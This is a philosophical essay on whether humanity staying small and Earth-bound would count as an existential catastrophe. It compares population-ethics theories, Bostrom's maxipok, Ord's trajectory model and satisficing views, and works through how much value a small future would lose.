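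### Is the category defective?

Torres devised the plateau to make Bostrom's classification look absurd. The world it describes is better than ours in most of the ways people care about, yet Bostrom's classification puts it in the same category as human extinction. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp attribute this to a "Techno-Utopian Approach", which they think dominates the field and which defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value rather than by human extinction. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that grouping stagnation with extinction could make the case for preventing extinction less persuasive, because technological maturity matters as a means of maximising the number of conscious beings, an aim that most people do not share.

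Calling a peaceful plateau an existential catastrophe looks even odder beside a disaster that humanity survives. Suppose a nuclear war kills most people, but the survivors rebuild and eventually reach a good, technologically mature future. Under maxipok, that is an OK outcome because it avoids existential catastrophe, while the peaceful plateau is not. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* gives a real example of this reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, was asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent that. He replied that enough should survive to form a viable breeding population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Someone who cared only about preventing extinction could have set the same minimum without mentioning the stars.

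A defender of the category can reply that two things in the same class need not be equally bad, since murder and shoplifting are both crimes. This seems right as a defence of the vocabulary, and Bostrom's remark about beneficial catastrophes supports it. But he also describes the other classes as "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, and maxipok gives every existential catastrophe the same weight. A police force told to minimise the number of crimes would similarly give murder and shoplifting the same weight.

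Torres's paper claimed that the difference in value between two scenarios would be "negligible" to a total utilitarian who took a long view. In the forum thread *Is existential risk a useless category?*, one reader replied that it would be negligible only relative to the gap between either scenario and utopia. The same applies to extinction and the plateau. On the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing in them, the plateau's 8 × 10^16 good lives are far better than none, even if they are a tiny fraction of what a large future would contain. Another reader objected that Torres had attacked only Bostrom's conception of existential risk, not the broader idea. That seems fair, since the definition by expected value does not count every plateau as an existential catastrophe.

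One respondent in the thread agreed with Torres that the plateau would not be an existential catastrophe and said they would be disappointed at most. They applied the term to a permanent fall in welfare or moral values far below present levels, for instance to pre-industrial levels. But they also counted the permanent loss of the ability to settle space as an existential catastrophe, because it would make eventual extinction inevitable.

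The exception is hard to justify on those grounds. Losing access to space need not reduce anyone's welfare below today's level for hundreds of millions of years, and every other future ends too. Bostrom himself describes humanity's eventual extinction through hard physical limits as an "existential success" if humanity has first realised a reasonably large part of its potential. Still, the respondent's view suggests a milder small future, in which most progress stops but people keep the ability to leave Earth. Torres's scenario seems to allow this, since a world with slightly better technology than ours would still have rockets.

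### What turns on the label

Whether a permanent plateau counts as an existential catastrophe matters because many people take the reduction of existential risk as a goal. Under Bostrom's classification, a permanent ban on dangerous technology would, by design, cause one of the harms that this goal is meant to prevent. He warns that a system strong enough to monitor the whole world or censor dangerous information indefinitely could lead to permanent stagnation, or to a flawed future under a repressive regime. Temporary restraint does not face the same objection. Bostrom regards a delay of even several million years as brief if humanity then makes good use of its resources, and he doubts that the shortest path to technological maturity is necessarily the best.

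The label also affects how to read estimates of existential risk. On Bostrom's definition, a 20% existential risk would include the chance of a happy plateau, though someone who favours restraint might take it to mean a 20% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom writes that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century are fairly typical, but the two figures in his supporting note are for extinction alone. One is 19%, from an informal poll, and the other is 9.5%, from an assumption in a British review of climate economics.

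### Futures between catastrophe and success

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Assadi object to maxipok for a more general reason. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), they argue that an action can greatly change the value of the future without changing the chance of existential catastrophe. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The gain from an action *x*, compared with a baseline *b*, is then

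(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the futures where catastrophe doesn't happen.

They apply this to a choice about world government. Small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If survival without the government is worth 1, forming it adds 0.01 by removing the extinction risk and subtracts 0.05 by making the future less valuable, a net loss of 0.04 in expected value. Under Maxipok, the government should still be formed, because a 5% loss is too small to count as a catastrophe. A permanent technological ban could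 pose the same kind of choice if it removed a small risk but made the future slightly worse from then on.

MacAskill and Assadi think maxipok would be justified if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value. Bostrom has acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is less useful if futures vary continuously between very bad and very good. But he has suggested that many good civilisations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, partly because a ruler with lasting power might learn what was morally best and not care. They also expect groups with different values might divide up space, in which case the future could achieve any fraction of the best possible value.

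Moral uncertainty gives them another reason to expect a range. The plateau is an example, although they do not discuss it. It belongs near extinction at the bottom of the scale if value rises in proportion to the number of good lives, but it may be close to the top if value has a low upper limit. Someone who gives weight to both theories might place it in between, but it is unclear where, because philosophers disagree about how to compare amounts of value across theories.

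They therefore recommend paying attention to any event if decisions about it could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. A permanent halt would almost certainly qualify, whether or not it was a catastrophe. Their suggestions include postponing irreversible decisions and having major treaties expire unless later governments renew them, which would favour temporary restraint over permanent restraint. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill presents the wider project as a complement to preventing near-term catastrophes such as extinction.

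A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* replied that the distinction may matter less than it seems. The commenter suggested that most lasting changes with predictable effects would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, and would therefore be existential catastrophes. The commenter allowed for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its share well and one that does not. If this is right, minimising existential risk may still be a good guide to many decisions, but it doesn't help with the plateau, because people disagree about whether a billion good years on Earth would be worth less than a tenth of a large future.

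## How much value is lost if humanity stays small?

Some theories of value imply that a small future would be worth almost as much as a large one, and others imply that it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. These theories belong to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

One can state the disagreement as the ratio of the small future's value to the large one's, with extinction set at zero. At a ratio of 1, humanity loses nothing by staying small, and at a ratio close to 0 it loses nearly all the value it could have had. The ratios below use Bostrom's estimates of 10^16 lives on Earth, 10^32 biological lives in the reachable universe and 10^52 lives if computers ran most minds. The calculations assume at first that all these lives are worth living and equally good.

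### Adding up every life

On the total view, the ratio of the small future's value to the large future's is the ratio of their numbers of lives. It is 10^−16 if the large future is biological and 10^−36 if most of its people are emulations.

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would cut off the billion years or more that humanity might still have on Earth. But if the total view is right and humanity can settle space, the difference in value between the small future and the large one is about 10^16 times the difference between extinction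 and the small future.

Bostrom's simplified framework shows why people find the total view attractive. He assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it is lived or on whether the person already exists. Each assumption seems fair to the people concerned. The total view also has a property that *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) calls separability, which means that when we compare two outcomes, we can ignore anyone who is equally well off in both. Without separability, whether we should settle Mars might depend on how happy people were in the Stone Age.

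The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies Parfit's repugnant conclusion: for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. If people in the biological space future had lives one trillionth as good as those on Earth in the small future, the space future would still contain 10,000 times as much wellbeing. Yet most of us would find it hard to believe that humanity had done well by choosing it.

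Critical-level views try to avoid this by subtracting a fixed positive level from the wellbeing of each life. A life below that level makes the outcome worse, even if the person living it is glad to be alive. If everyone in both futures is equally far above the level, the value ratio is the same as on the total view. But if the lives in the large future fall slightly below it, that future is worse than extinction, and the more people it contains, the worse it is. Tarsney and Thomas call the general problem the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. For any population of people with miserable lives, critical-level views imply that there is a worse population in which everyone has a life worth living.

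### Giving less weight to numbers

On the average view, an outcome is as good as the average wellbeing of the people in it. If lives are equally good in both futures, the value ratio is 1, however many people each future contains. If people in the large future lived twice as well, the ratio would be 0.5, and if crowding made their lives worse than those in the small future, the small future would be better. The view avoids the repugnant conclusion because a large population of barely happy people has a low average.

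However, the average view has implausible consequences of its own. Tarsney and Thomas consider 10 billion people, each with wellbeing of 1. On the average view, raising everyone to 2 is better than adding new people at 1.5, even if the number of new people is astronomical. The view can also favour adding one miserable person over adding many people with positive wellbeing. If 1,000 people have wellbeing of 10, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to about 9.98, while adding 1,000 people at 1 lowers it to 5.5. The view also gives little support to a long small future. If all lives are equally good, a history that ends next century has the same average as one that lasts a billion years.

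Variable-value views combine the two approaches. They multiply average wellbeing by a function of population size that rises at first and then levels off. One such function is 1 − exp(−*N*/10^15), where *N* is the number of lives. It equals about 0.99995 for the small future and almost exactly 1 for either large one, so the value ratio is nearly 1. But this depends on the choice of 10^15, and with 10^20 the ratio would be about 0.0001. Anyone who claims that the small future is nearly as good as possible must therefore explain why extra lives stop adding much value before the total reaches 10^16 rather than after.

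Value might instead grow with the logarithm of the number of lives, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Extra lives then matter less and less, but value has no ceiling. The value ratio is 16/32, or 0.5, for the biological future and 16/52, or about 0.31, for the emulated one. These ratios depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. Counting lives in units of 10 billion, and adding one before taking the logarithm so that extinction still has a value of zero, lowers them to about 0.27 and 0.14.

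### Counting only people who will exist anyway

Person-affecting views are based on the idea that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. The simplest versions count only what happens to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. They leave out the happiness of people who would exist only if we made a particular choice, mainly on the grounds that nobody suffers a loss by never being born.

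On such a view, the large future's extra lives do not make it better, so the two futures are equally good if people alive today fare equally well on the way to either. If extinction would also leave today's people no worse off, as when everyone freely decides not to have children, all three outcomes are equally good and the value ratio is undefined (zero divided by zero). A large future could still be better if the technology behind it extended the lives of people now living, or worse if that technology put them at risk.

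Person-affecting views face the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Any major policy on technology changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries entirely different people will exist. Suppose that one policy produces a billion years of excellent lives on Earth and another produces a billion years of lives barely worth living. The second policy harms nobody in the distant future, because the people who live under it would not otherwise have existed. A simple person-affecting view therefore gives no reason based on the distant future to prefer a good small future to a mediocre one. Some versions avoid this by comparing whoever lives in one future with whoever lives in the other, but they need a rule for comparing groups of different sizes.

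### The lives that humanity cannot affect

The ratios for the average and variable-value views left out everyone outside the two futures. But these theories rank whole histories of the universe, including lives that our choices cannot affect. Tarsney and Thomas call these lives the background population, and prove that when it is large, many theories of this kind behave as if they added up the value of each life.

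The average view shows how this happens. Let *Z* be the number of background lives and *z* their average wellbeing, and let a future add *N* lives with wellbeing *w*. The overall average then changes by

*N*(*w* − *z*)/(*N* + *Z*)

If *Z* is much smaller than *N*, the change is close to *w* − *z* regardless of how many people the future contains. If *Z* is much larger than *N*, the change is close to *N*(*w* − *z*)/*Z*, which grows in proportion to *N*. In that second case, the average view gives the same answers as a critical-level view whose critical level is *z*.

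About 10^11 humans have ever lived, which is too few to matter here, but Tarsney and Thomas also count animals. They assume that at least 10^11 wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives at least 6.6 × 10^17 past mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20.

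Adding only the mammals lowers the average view's ratio for the biological future from 1 to about 0.015. With 10^20 background lives, the ratio falls to 0.0001. The table compares the theories, assuming that the human lives are equally good and better than the background average.

| Theory | Ratio to 10^32 lives | Ratio to 10^52 lives | Ratio to 10^32 lives, with 10^20 background lives |
|---|---|---|---|
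| Total view | 10^−16 | 10^−36 | 10^−16 |
| Critical-level view, all human lives above the level | 10^−16 | 10^−36 | 10^−16 |
| Average view | 1 | 1 | 10^−4 |
| Average wellbeing × (1 − exp(−*N*/10^15)) | almost 1 | almost 1 | 10^−4 |
| Logarithm of the number of lives | 0.5 | 0.31 | 4 × 10^−6 |

Tarsney and Thomas do not discuss the logarithm, but it behaves in much the same way if it applies to everyone who ever lives. If the background population were far larger than the large future, all of these theories would give a ratio close to the total view's.

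Such a background would need to include aliens. The universe appears to be at least 154 times larger than the part humanity could ever reach, so if spacefaring civilisations are common, at least 99% of them should be beyond our influence. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident about this than about the number of past animals, since nobody knows whether such civilisations exist. If they do, their inhabitants might live better than humans ever will. Adding human lives would then lower the universal average, making the large future worse than the small one by that measure.

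One could object that a mouse should not count as much as a person. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this seems to violate impartiality, and that the background population would remain large anyway. Weighting animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces their lowest estimate of it to about 10^13, which still makes survival very important on the average view in their example. They suppose that 10 billion people now have wellbeing of 1, and that 10^17 future people, about as many as could live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable, will have wellbeing of 2 unless a catastrophe with a 50% chance of happening prevents them from existing. With no background population, reducing that chance by 1 in 10,000 would justify each person alive today giving up only 0.0002 units of wellbeing. With 10^13 background lives, it would justify each of them giving up about 0.4 units.

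But 10^13 background lives hardly affect the comparison between a small and a large future, where the average view's ratio is still 0.999. Someone who held the average view and counted animals this way would have strong reason to prevent extinction but almost none to want more than a small future.

Another way to shrink the background is to count only lives that our choices could still influence. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also set people with the same values against each other. Suppose Ann and then Ben each try to maximise average wellbeing in the part of the future they can affect. Ann creates either a person with wellbeing 0, who will die before Ben chooses, or a person with wellbeing −1, who will still be alive afterwards. Ben then creates either three people at 5 or one at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben creates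 the one at 6, and her average is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben must include that person in his average, so he creates the three at 5, and her average is 3.5. Ann therefore creates the person at −1, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

The result extends to many egalitarian theories. With a large background population, these converge with prioritarianism, which also adds up lives but gives more weight to improvements for people who are badly off. At least one egalitarian theory is an exception. It gives people sharply less weight the better off they are compared with everyone else. With a suitable background population, it implies that adding a single excellent life could be so bad that no number of even better lives would make up for it.

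This weakens one reason for preferring the average view, which is that it avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it doesn't prove that the total view is correct. If the background average is zero, the average view implies that adding enough people with barely good lives is better than adding fewer people with excellent ones.

### Lasting longer and reaching higher

A large future might be better because it lasts longer or because more of value happens at each moment. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, separates the two by drawing the value of humanity as a curve over time. The height of the curve, *v*(*t*), is the value that humanity produces per year at time *t*. If humanity's future lasts for *τ* years, its total value *V* is the area under the curve:

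*V* = ∫₀^τ *v*(*t*) d*t* = average height × *τ*

The curve for a small future is long but fairly low, while the curve for a large future is much higher and perhaps longer too. Ord notes that descendants who moved to other stars could survive at least a thousand times as long as Earth remains habitable, or about a trillion years. Bostrom estimates that a billion people on Earth would live 10^18 years in total, compared with 10^34 in a biological space future. If the space future lasted a trillion years, its average population would be 10^22. Its longer duration would then account for a factor of 1,000 in the 10^16-fold gap between the futures, and its larger population for a factor of 10^13.

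This matters because some theories give weight to duration but not to population. One such theory averages the wellbeing of the people alive in each year, then adds up those averages over time. On that theory, the value ratio is 1 in 1,000. Harry's Earth under an artificial sun, which could last 9.1 quadrillion years, would be about 9,000 times as good as the trillion-year space civilisation, despite its far smaller population.

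Ord's model works only for theories that can assign value to particular times and add it up. It excludes theories that take the average over everyone who ever lives, and theories on which extra lives matter less as the total number in history grows. This rules out the logarithm and the levelling function in the table, although similar functions applied to the population at each moment would fit. The model also doesn't give extra weight to the near future, as economists often do. If we discounted value by 1% a year, a life 10,000 years from now would count for about 4 × 10^−44 of a life today. The biological space future would then be worth very little more than the small one, unless humanity expanded very quickly. Ord rejects such discounting because people deserve equal treatment whenever they live.

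In the same model, a delay loses far less value than permanent restraint. Suppose humanity pauses for a century and then follows the same path as before. If its end date is fixed and it would have spent a trillion years at its peak, it loses at most about one part in ten billion of its value. If the end comes from something humanity does on the way, such as inventing a lethal technology, the delay postpones the end too, and humanity gains an extra century at today's level. Permanent restraint loses the difference in value per year between the large future and the small one, for as long as the large future would have lasted.

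### Why a pleasant future might fall far short

Even a large future could waste most of its potential. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion wonderfully happy people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond. People are free, war has ended, nature has recovered, animals hardly suffer, and science continues to advance without endangering anyone. This future is more ambitious than Torres's plateau, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it would probably achieve only a small part of what was possible.

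They measure value by asking which gambles would be worth taking. Their "best feasible future" is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of possible outcomes. If a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than a guarantee of some other future, then that other future is worth less than half as much as the best feasible one. They admit that this makes their conclusion hard to believe, since it implies that the gamble would be better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful.

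Their first argument is that one mistake could ruin an otherwise good future. Many past societies accepted slavery without seeing it as a serious wrong, and future societies could make errors that are just as hard for them to see. They might treat digital minds as property, misunderstand what makes a life go well, or let a few people claim most of space. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by multiplying five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48, but one at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034, because at least one factor is usually low. If size is one of the factors and value rises in proportion to it, a small future has low value however well it does on everything else.

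The example assumes that the factors should be multiplied, which is itself a moral assumption. If they were added, a future could make up for a weakness in one by doing well in others. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore also compare different ways value might depend on resources. If value is proportional to resources, even a civilisation that filled the Milky Way and used its resources in nearly the best possible way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, because humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies.

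A ceiling on value supports the case for a small future only if it applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for a modest civilisation to approach. If it applies to the whole universe, humanity can contribute so little that each addition counts almost in full, for much the same reason that the average view behaves like an additive one when the background population is large.

Even then, the result depends on how the theory combines good and bad. Suppose good things and bad things have separate limits, and a common-sense utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the limit on good. A civilisation spread across all reachable stars would miss half the achievable value if it contained just one star system's worth of bad things. On this view, a small future might be among the best available, but only if it had almost no suffering, which rules out factory farms.

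The main exception to Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument is a theory that subtracts the bad from the good first and then applies a low limit to the difference humanity makes. Under this theory, a small future could be nearly as good as the best possible one, even with a fair amount of suffering. They find the theory implausible. It implies that if a million galaxies of good things were exactly balanced by a million galaxies of bad things, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise the value of the whole from that of extinction to nearly the best possible. It can also rank one option above another that has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall goodness.

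These are serious objections, but Moorhouse and MacAskill also object that the theory represents only a small share of the possible views. That objection is weaker, because the number of alternative formulas is little evidence of which one is right. People who think a common-sense utopia would be nearly ideal may hold one of the few theories on which that is true.

Someone unsure which theory is correct might take an average. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future on an unbounded theory and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones. If all three are equally likely, the average is about 0.53. But this assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on each theory, which they reject. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the universe within humanity's reach was more than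 a billion times larger than they had thought. On this method, that discovery should have cut the unbounded theory's weight by a factor of more than a billion, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most plausible methods give the unbounded theory more influence, though they do not claim to have settled the matter.

A future with a low ratio also need not be bleak, since the people living in it could have lives far better than ours. A reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* cautions against thinking of a future as barren or neutral merely because it achieves 10^−5 of the best feasible value.

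### Would self-interest keep humanity small?

People might choose a small future for reasons that have little to do with its overall value. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares them with NIMBYs ("not in my back yard"), residents who oppose new housing near their homes. These residents expect more neighbours to make their lives worse, and the people who would move in have little say. People already alive might likewise keep the future small because they expect a less crowded universe to suit them better. Those who would have lived in the large future can't object, because they don't exist, and there is no equivalent of the property developers who sometimes take the newcomers' side.

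The post assumes something close to the total view, on which this choice would lose most of the future's value. It also suggests that self-interest may influence reactions to the repugnant conclusion. People comparing a small utopia with a huge mediocre world tend to imagine losing their own place in the utopia, and may mistake their dislike of that for a moral judgement. This might explain some of the reaction, but someone can still find the mediocre world worse after imagining that they would live in neither.

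According to the post, existing people might lose from expansion, for instance if many of them wanted a planet to themselves. But a larger population could produce more art and science and offer more ways to live. Digital people might also be able to change their own preferences and choose tastes that take few resources to satisfy.

One commenter doubted that material self-interest would keep the future small. The Milky Way has enough stars to give everyone now alive a solar system, and it probably contains less than a billionth of the stars humanity could reach. People could therefore be as rich as they liked and still leave almost all of those stars for others. The commenter thought taste would matter more, since some people may prefer an untouched universe to one packed with happy lives. If so, the housing analogy fails for most of the universe, because the people who kept it empty would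 gain only the satisfaction of knowing it was empty.

Another commenter, who accepted the label of cosmic NIMBY, said that most opponents of expansion they knew of had moral or practical reasons. Some held different views on population ethics, and others doubted that anyone today could influence the distant future. The commenter also feared that vast space projects would repeat the exploitation and planning failures of colonialism. Pointing out that some people benefit from a small future does not answer these reasons to question whether a large one would be good.

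A third commenter argued that campaigns to restrict AI could encourage a lasting hostility to growth, and so leave humanity with a smaller future even if the campaigners did not intend it. The post's author replied that people could slow AI while still advancing space exploration, biology and nuclear power, but agreed that this risk was a reason to aim the campaigns narrowly at the most advanced AI systems.

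Self-interest also might not keep the future small for long. According to the post, if a small group consistently had more children or was keener to expand, its descendants could eventually make up most of the population. To prevent this, the majority would have to stop that group from expanding, generation after generation, or persuade it not to want to.

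## Can a future be good enough without being as large as possible?

Someone who denies that humanity must aim for the best possible future can accept a small one as good enough, even if it falls far short of the best. Philosophers have also offered reasons to care about humanity's future that do not depend on how much welfare it contains, and most of these reasons depend little on the number of people.

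### Settling for enough

The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for choosing the first option one finds that is good enough. He had in mind people with limited time and information. In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Slote defended the stronger idea that an option can be permissible because it is good enough, even when the chooser knows of a better one. Slote imagined a fairy-tale hero who could wish for anything and asked only that he and his family be comfortably well off.

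The argument for a small future would then have three premises: there is a level at which a future is good enough, the small future reaches it, and nobody acts wrongly by choosing an option that reaches it. The conclusion is only that humanity may choose the small future. It may also choose the large one.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how one defines "good enough". If a future is good enough when everyone has what they need for a good life and humanity lasts a very long time, Torres's plateau qualifies. If a future must achieve some fraction of the value of the best one humanity could have had, the plateau falls far short, because on the total view it has about 10^−16 of the value of a biological space future. A satisficer who accepts the total view therefore needs a fixed level to count the plateau as good enough, and has to explain why that level should not rise when people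 discover that far more is possible.

A fixed level of "good enough" is attractive partly because it limits what people now must do for the future. A review of Ord's *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books supposes that every century of civilisation is equally valuable and carries a one-in-six chance of extinction. Humanity can then expect another six centuries. Halving the risk for good would add six more, and halving it again would add twelve, so each halving is worth more than the last. The reviewer fears that this reasoning would make people "moral slaves" to the future. A satisficer could stop reducing the risk once the future was secure enough. However, this applies to length as well as size, so someone who thinks 8 billion people are enough has to explain why a million years would not be enough too.

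Critics of satisficing, including the philosopher Ben Bradley, object that it seems to let people prevent good things for no reason. Suppose humanity could settle a second planet without burdening or endangering anyone, and all the settlers would flourish. It would be odd to forbid this merely because life on Earth was already good enough.

A defender of the small future can reply that pursuing the large future does carry a risk, because the technologies that lead to it might kill everyone. But this reply may make satisficing unnecessary, since people who maximise expected value also take risk into account. If extinction is worth 0, the plateau 1 and a large future 100, they would give up a guaranteed plateau for any chance of the large future above 1%. Satisficing makes a difference only if it allows humanity to refuse gambles that have a higher expected value than the plateau.

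One rule is to maximise the chance that the future will be good enough. Bostrom's maxipok has this form, but it sets the standard so high that the plateau fails. If we lowered the standard until the plateau passed, we would have to choose a guaranteed plateau over a gamble with a 99% chance of a large future and a 1% chance of extinction. Many people would welcome that result. But we would still have to choose the plateau if the risk of extinction were one in a billion, which is much harder to accept. A sensible satisficer would therefore have to give some weight to how far a future exceeds the standard.

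### Valuing humanity apart from its numbers

Billions of people will die whether or not humanity survives. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people still think extinction would be terrible for some reason beyond the deaths it involved, and that the key difference seems to be that nobody would be left alive afterwards. Some philosophers explain this by the number of good lives that would never be lived. Others hold that humanity is itself valuable and that people should conserve it.

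Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, takes the second approach. He argues that humanity has "final" value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art, cultures and wonders of nature may be. Responding properly to this value includes being disposed to ensure that humanity survives. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, quotes Frick as wanting humanity to survive "in a flourishing state" rather than grimly struggle on, and notes that Frick would let the reason to preserve humanity give way if future lives were bad enough.

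This gives us a reason to want a future that is long and good, but not necessarily large. Someone who values a painting wants it to last but doesn't usually want a million copies. Baum and colleagues likewise describe Frick's theory as one that values humanity's survival and flourishing but not the size of its population at any one time.

Still, final value alone cannot make the small future good enough. Both futures preserve humanity, and if extra happy lives are also valuable, the large future contains so many of them that they could outweigh everything else. Frick's argument therefore supports the small future only when combined with the claim that we have no reason to create happy people for their own sake. His article discusses a claim of this kind, the "Intuition of Neutrality". Those who value survival may also have a practical reason to want a somewhat larger civilisation, because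 a second settlement could greatly increase humanity's life expectancy.

What counts as humanity also matters. *'Humanity'*, a philosophical paper on the concept, points out that Frick asks what "the survival of humanity" means but gives no positive answer. His argument gives no reason to forbid creating posthuman descendants if they would continue humanity, but it might favour a permanent ban if they would replace it.

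Samuel Scheffler starts from what people already care about. In *Death and the Afterlife*, he imagines that everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but no new generation follows. He thinks many people would lose confidence in the value of what they were doing. A cancer researcher might see little point in work that would take decades to help anyone, and even artists and scholars usually assume that their traditions will continue. If he is right, people alive now depend on the existence of future generations, even though those generations never do anything for them. This bears on the complaint in The New York Review of Books that Ord does not fully explain why humanity's eventual disappearance should matter to the living.

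These attachments support a continued future, but perhaps not a very long one, since few present projects need a billion years. Scheffler also thinks there are reasons that do not depend on attachment. In a passage that Fanciullo quotes, Scheffler describes a reason to keep "the chain of human generations" going indefinitely, in circumstances that let people flourish. This reason supports a long future but does not require any generation to be large.

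According to Fanciullo, Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that letting humanity die out would wrong the earlier people who made grave sacrifices for later generations and for humanity's long-term future. Those sacrifices will have been worthwhile only if later generations exist and have lives worth living. This argument also supports continued existence, but it favours a large future only if the people who made the sacrifices were hoping for one. That might be true of astronauts who died exploring space, but it is unlikely to be true of most people who fought for their children's freedom.

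G. A. Cohen's argument for conserving what is already valuable bears more directly on technological change. He held that we have reason to keep a particular valuable thing that exists, not just the amount of value it contains, so it can be right to refuse to replace it with something slightly better. Mogensen cites Cohen and Frick in describing the view that humanity is an appropriate thing to value in this way.

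On this view, one could regret the loss of human life as it is now even if posthuman life would be better. But Cohen's reason to preserve what exists is not absolute, so a large enough improvement might still justify the change. The reason is also compatible with adding new things. If some people settled other planets while others kept their way of life on Earth, nothing valuable would have been replaced. Cohen's argument supports keeping a human society like ours for as long as possible, but it counts against expansion only if expansion would destroy that society.

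Fanciullo objects to theories that give humanity value beyond the welfare of its members. He compares extinction with a future in which every life is just short of worth living, then improves the lives one at a time until every life is barely worth living. If humanity's existence has value of its own, some future in this series with more bad lives than good ones seems to be better than extinction. Fanciullo thinks a defender can avoid this only by placing arbitrary restrictions on when humanity's existence counts as valuable.

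This objection seems to damage the theories in general more than the case for a small future. The lives on Torres's plateau are good, so humanity's extra value does not have to compensate for misery. And someone who cares about human knowledge, art and love might accept that a world with very slightly more bad than good could be better than an empty one. But if Fanciullo is right that only welfare matters, and the value of the future depends on the number and quality of its lives, these arguments no longer support a small future over a large one.

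### Sufficiency on a finite planet

Ecological economists, who study the economy as part of the natural world, came to the idea of a small future by thinking about resources. Herman Daly, the best-known advocate of a steady-state economy, wanted population and material use to stay roughly constant at a level the planet could sustain. He proposed that humanity aim for the greatest number of lives over time, with a standard of living sufficient for a good life.

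Suppose Earth has a stock of irreplaceable resources *R*, and each person needs an amount *s* for a good life. The stock can then support at most *R*/*s* good lives. If people use twice what they need, it can support only half as many. In this simple version, the limit is the same whether the lives are spread over a thousand years or a million. A long future becomes better once we add renewable resources, such as sunlight and soil, because a population small enough not to damage them can use them for longer.

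Under Daly's aim, each person needs only enough for a sufficient life, but no number of people is enough. The aim therefore supports a small future only as long as Earth's resources set the limit. If humanity could safely use the resources of other planets, *R* would be vastly larger, and the same aim would favour settling them. Anyone who uses Daly's reasoning against a large future has to either argue that space will never provide a sufficient life for many people or give up Daly's concern for the number of lives.

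Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who taught Daly, doubted that even a steady-state economy could last. He argued that any economy uses up concentrated materials and energy and leaves them in less useful forms, so even an economy of constant size would run down the planet's finite stocks. In 1975 he suggested that humanity's destiny might be a short but exciting and extravagant life rather than a long and uneventful one. This was speculation about what people might turn out to be like, and he also proposed reforms to conserve resources for later generations.

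Taken as a claim about value, though, the remark challenges the case for a small future in an unusual way. On this view, humanity need not become large, but lasting a long time would not make up for being dull. The view also supports dangerous development only if the danger brings excitement to people who want it, and those who would die in the catastrophe might not agree that the excitement had been worth it.

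### Unfinished business

In "Unfinished Business", Jonathan Knutzen develops Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that early extinction would be unfortunate partly because it would leave important business undone. This differs from regretting the loss of happy lives, since abandoning a scientific theory just before completing it might be a loss even if people were just as happy pursuing other things.

Ord appeals to a similar thought when he discusses humanity's potential, since he hopes that humanity will achieve things far beyond anything in its past. According to The New York Review of Books, Jonathan Schell called the prospect of human extinction "a death in the cradle" in his work on nuclear war in the early 1980s. The comparison fits extinction this century, but it fits the billion-year plateau much less well, since that is more like a long life spent in one town.

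How strongly the argument counts against a small future depends on what the business is. People could abolish slavery and extreme poverty, write histories and prove theorems without leaving Earth or building new kinds of machine. They might need more advanced technology to cure ageing, and they would have to leave the solar system to explore others. A ban on a few dangerous technologies would still allow most of the work that requires neither space travel nor new machines, while Torres's complete halt to progress might end some of that work too.

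Finished projects usually suggest new ones. If every unanswered question or unexplored place counts as an unfinished project, any civilisation will leave some behind, including one that fills the reachable universe. If only the most important projects count, humanity might finish them on Earth. An advocate of the large future has to identify an important project that can only be completed in space or with the restricted technology, and show that completing it matters more than the projects people could complete on Earth.

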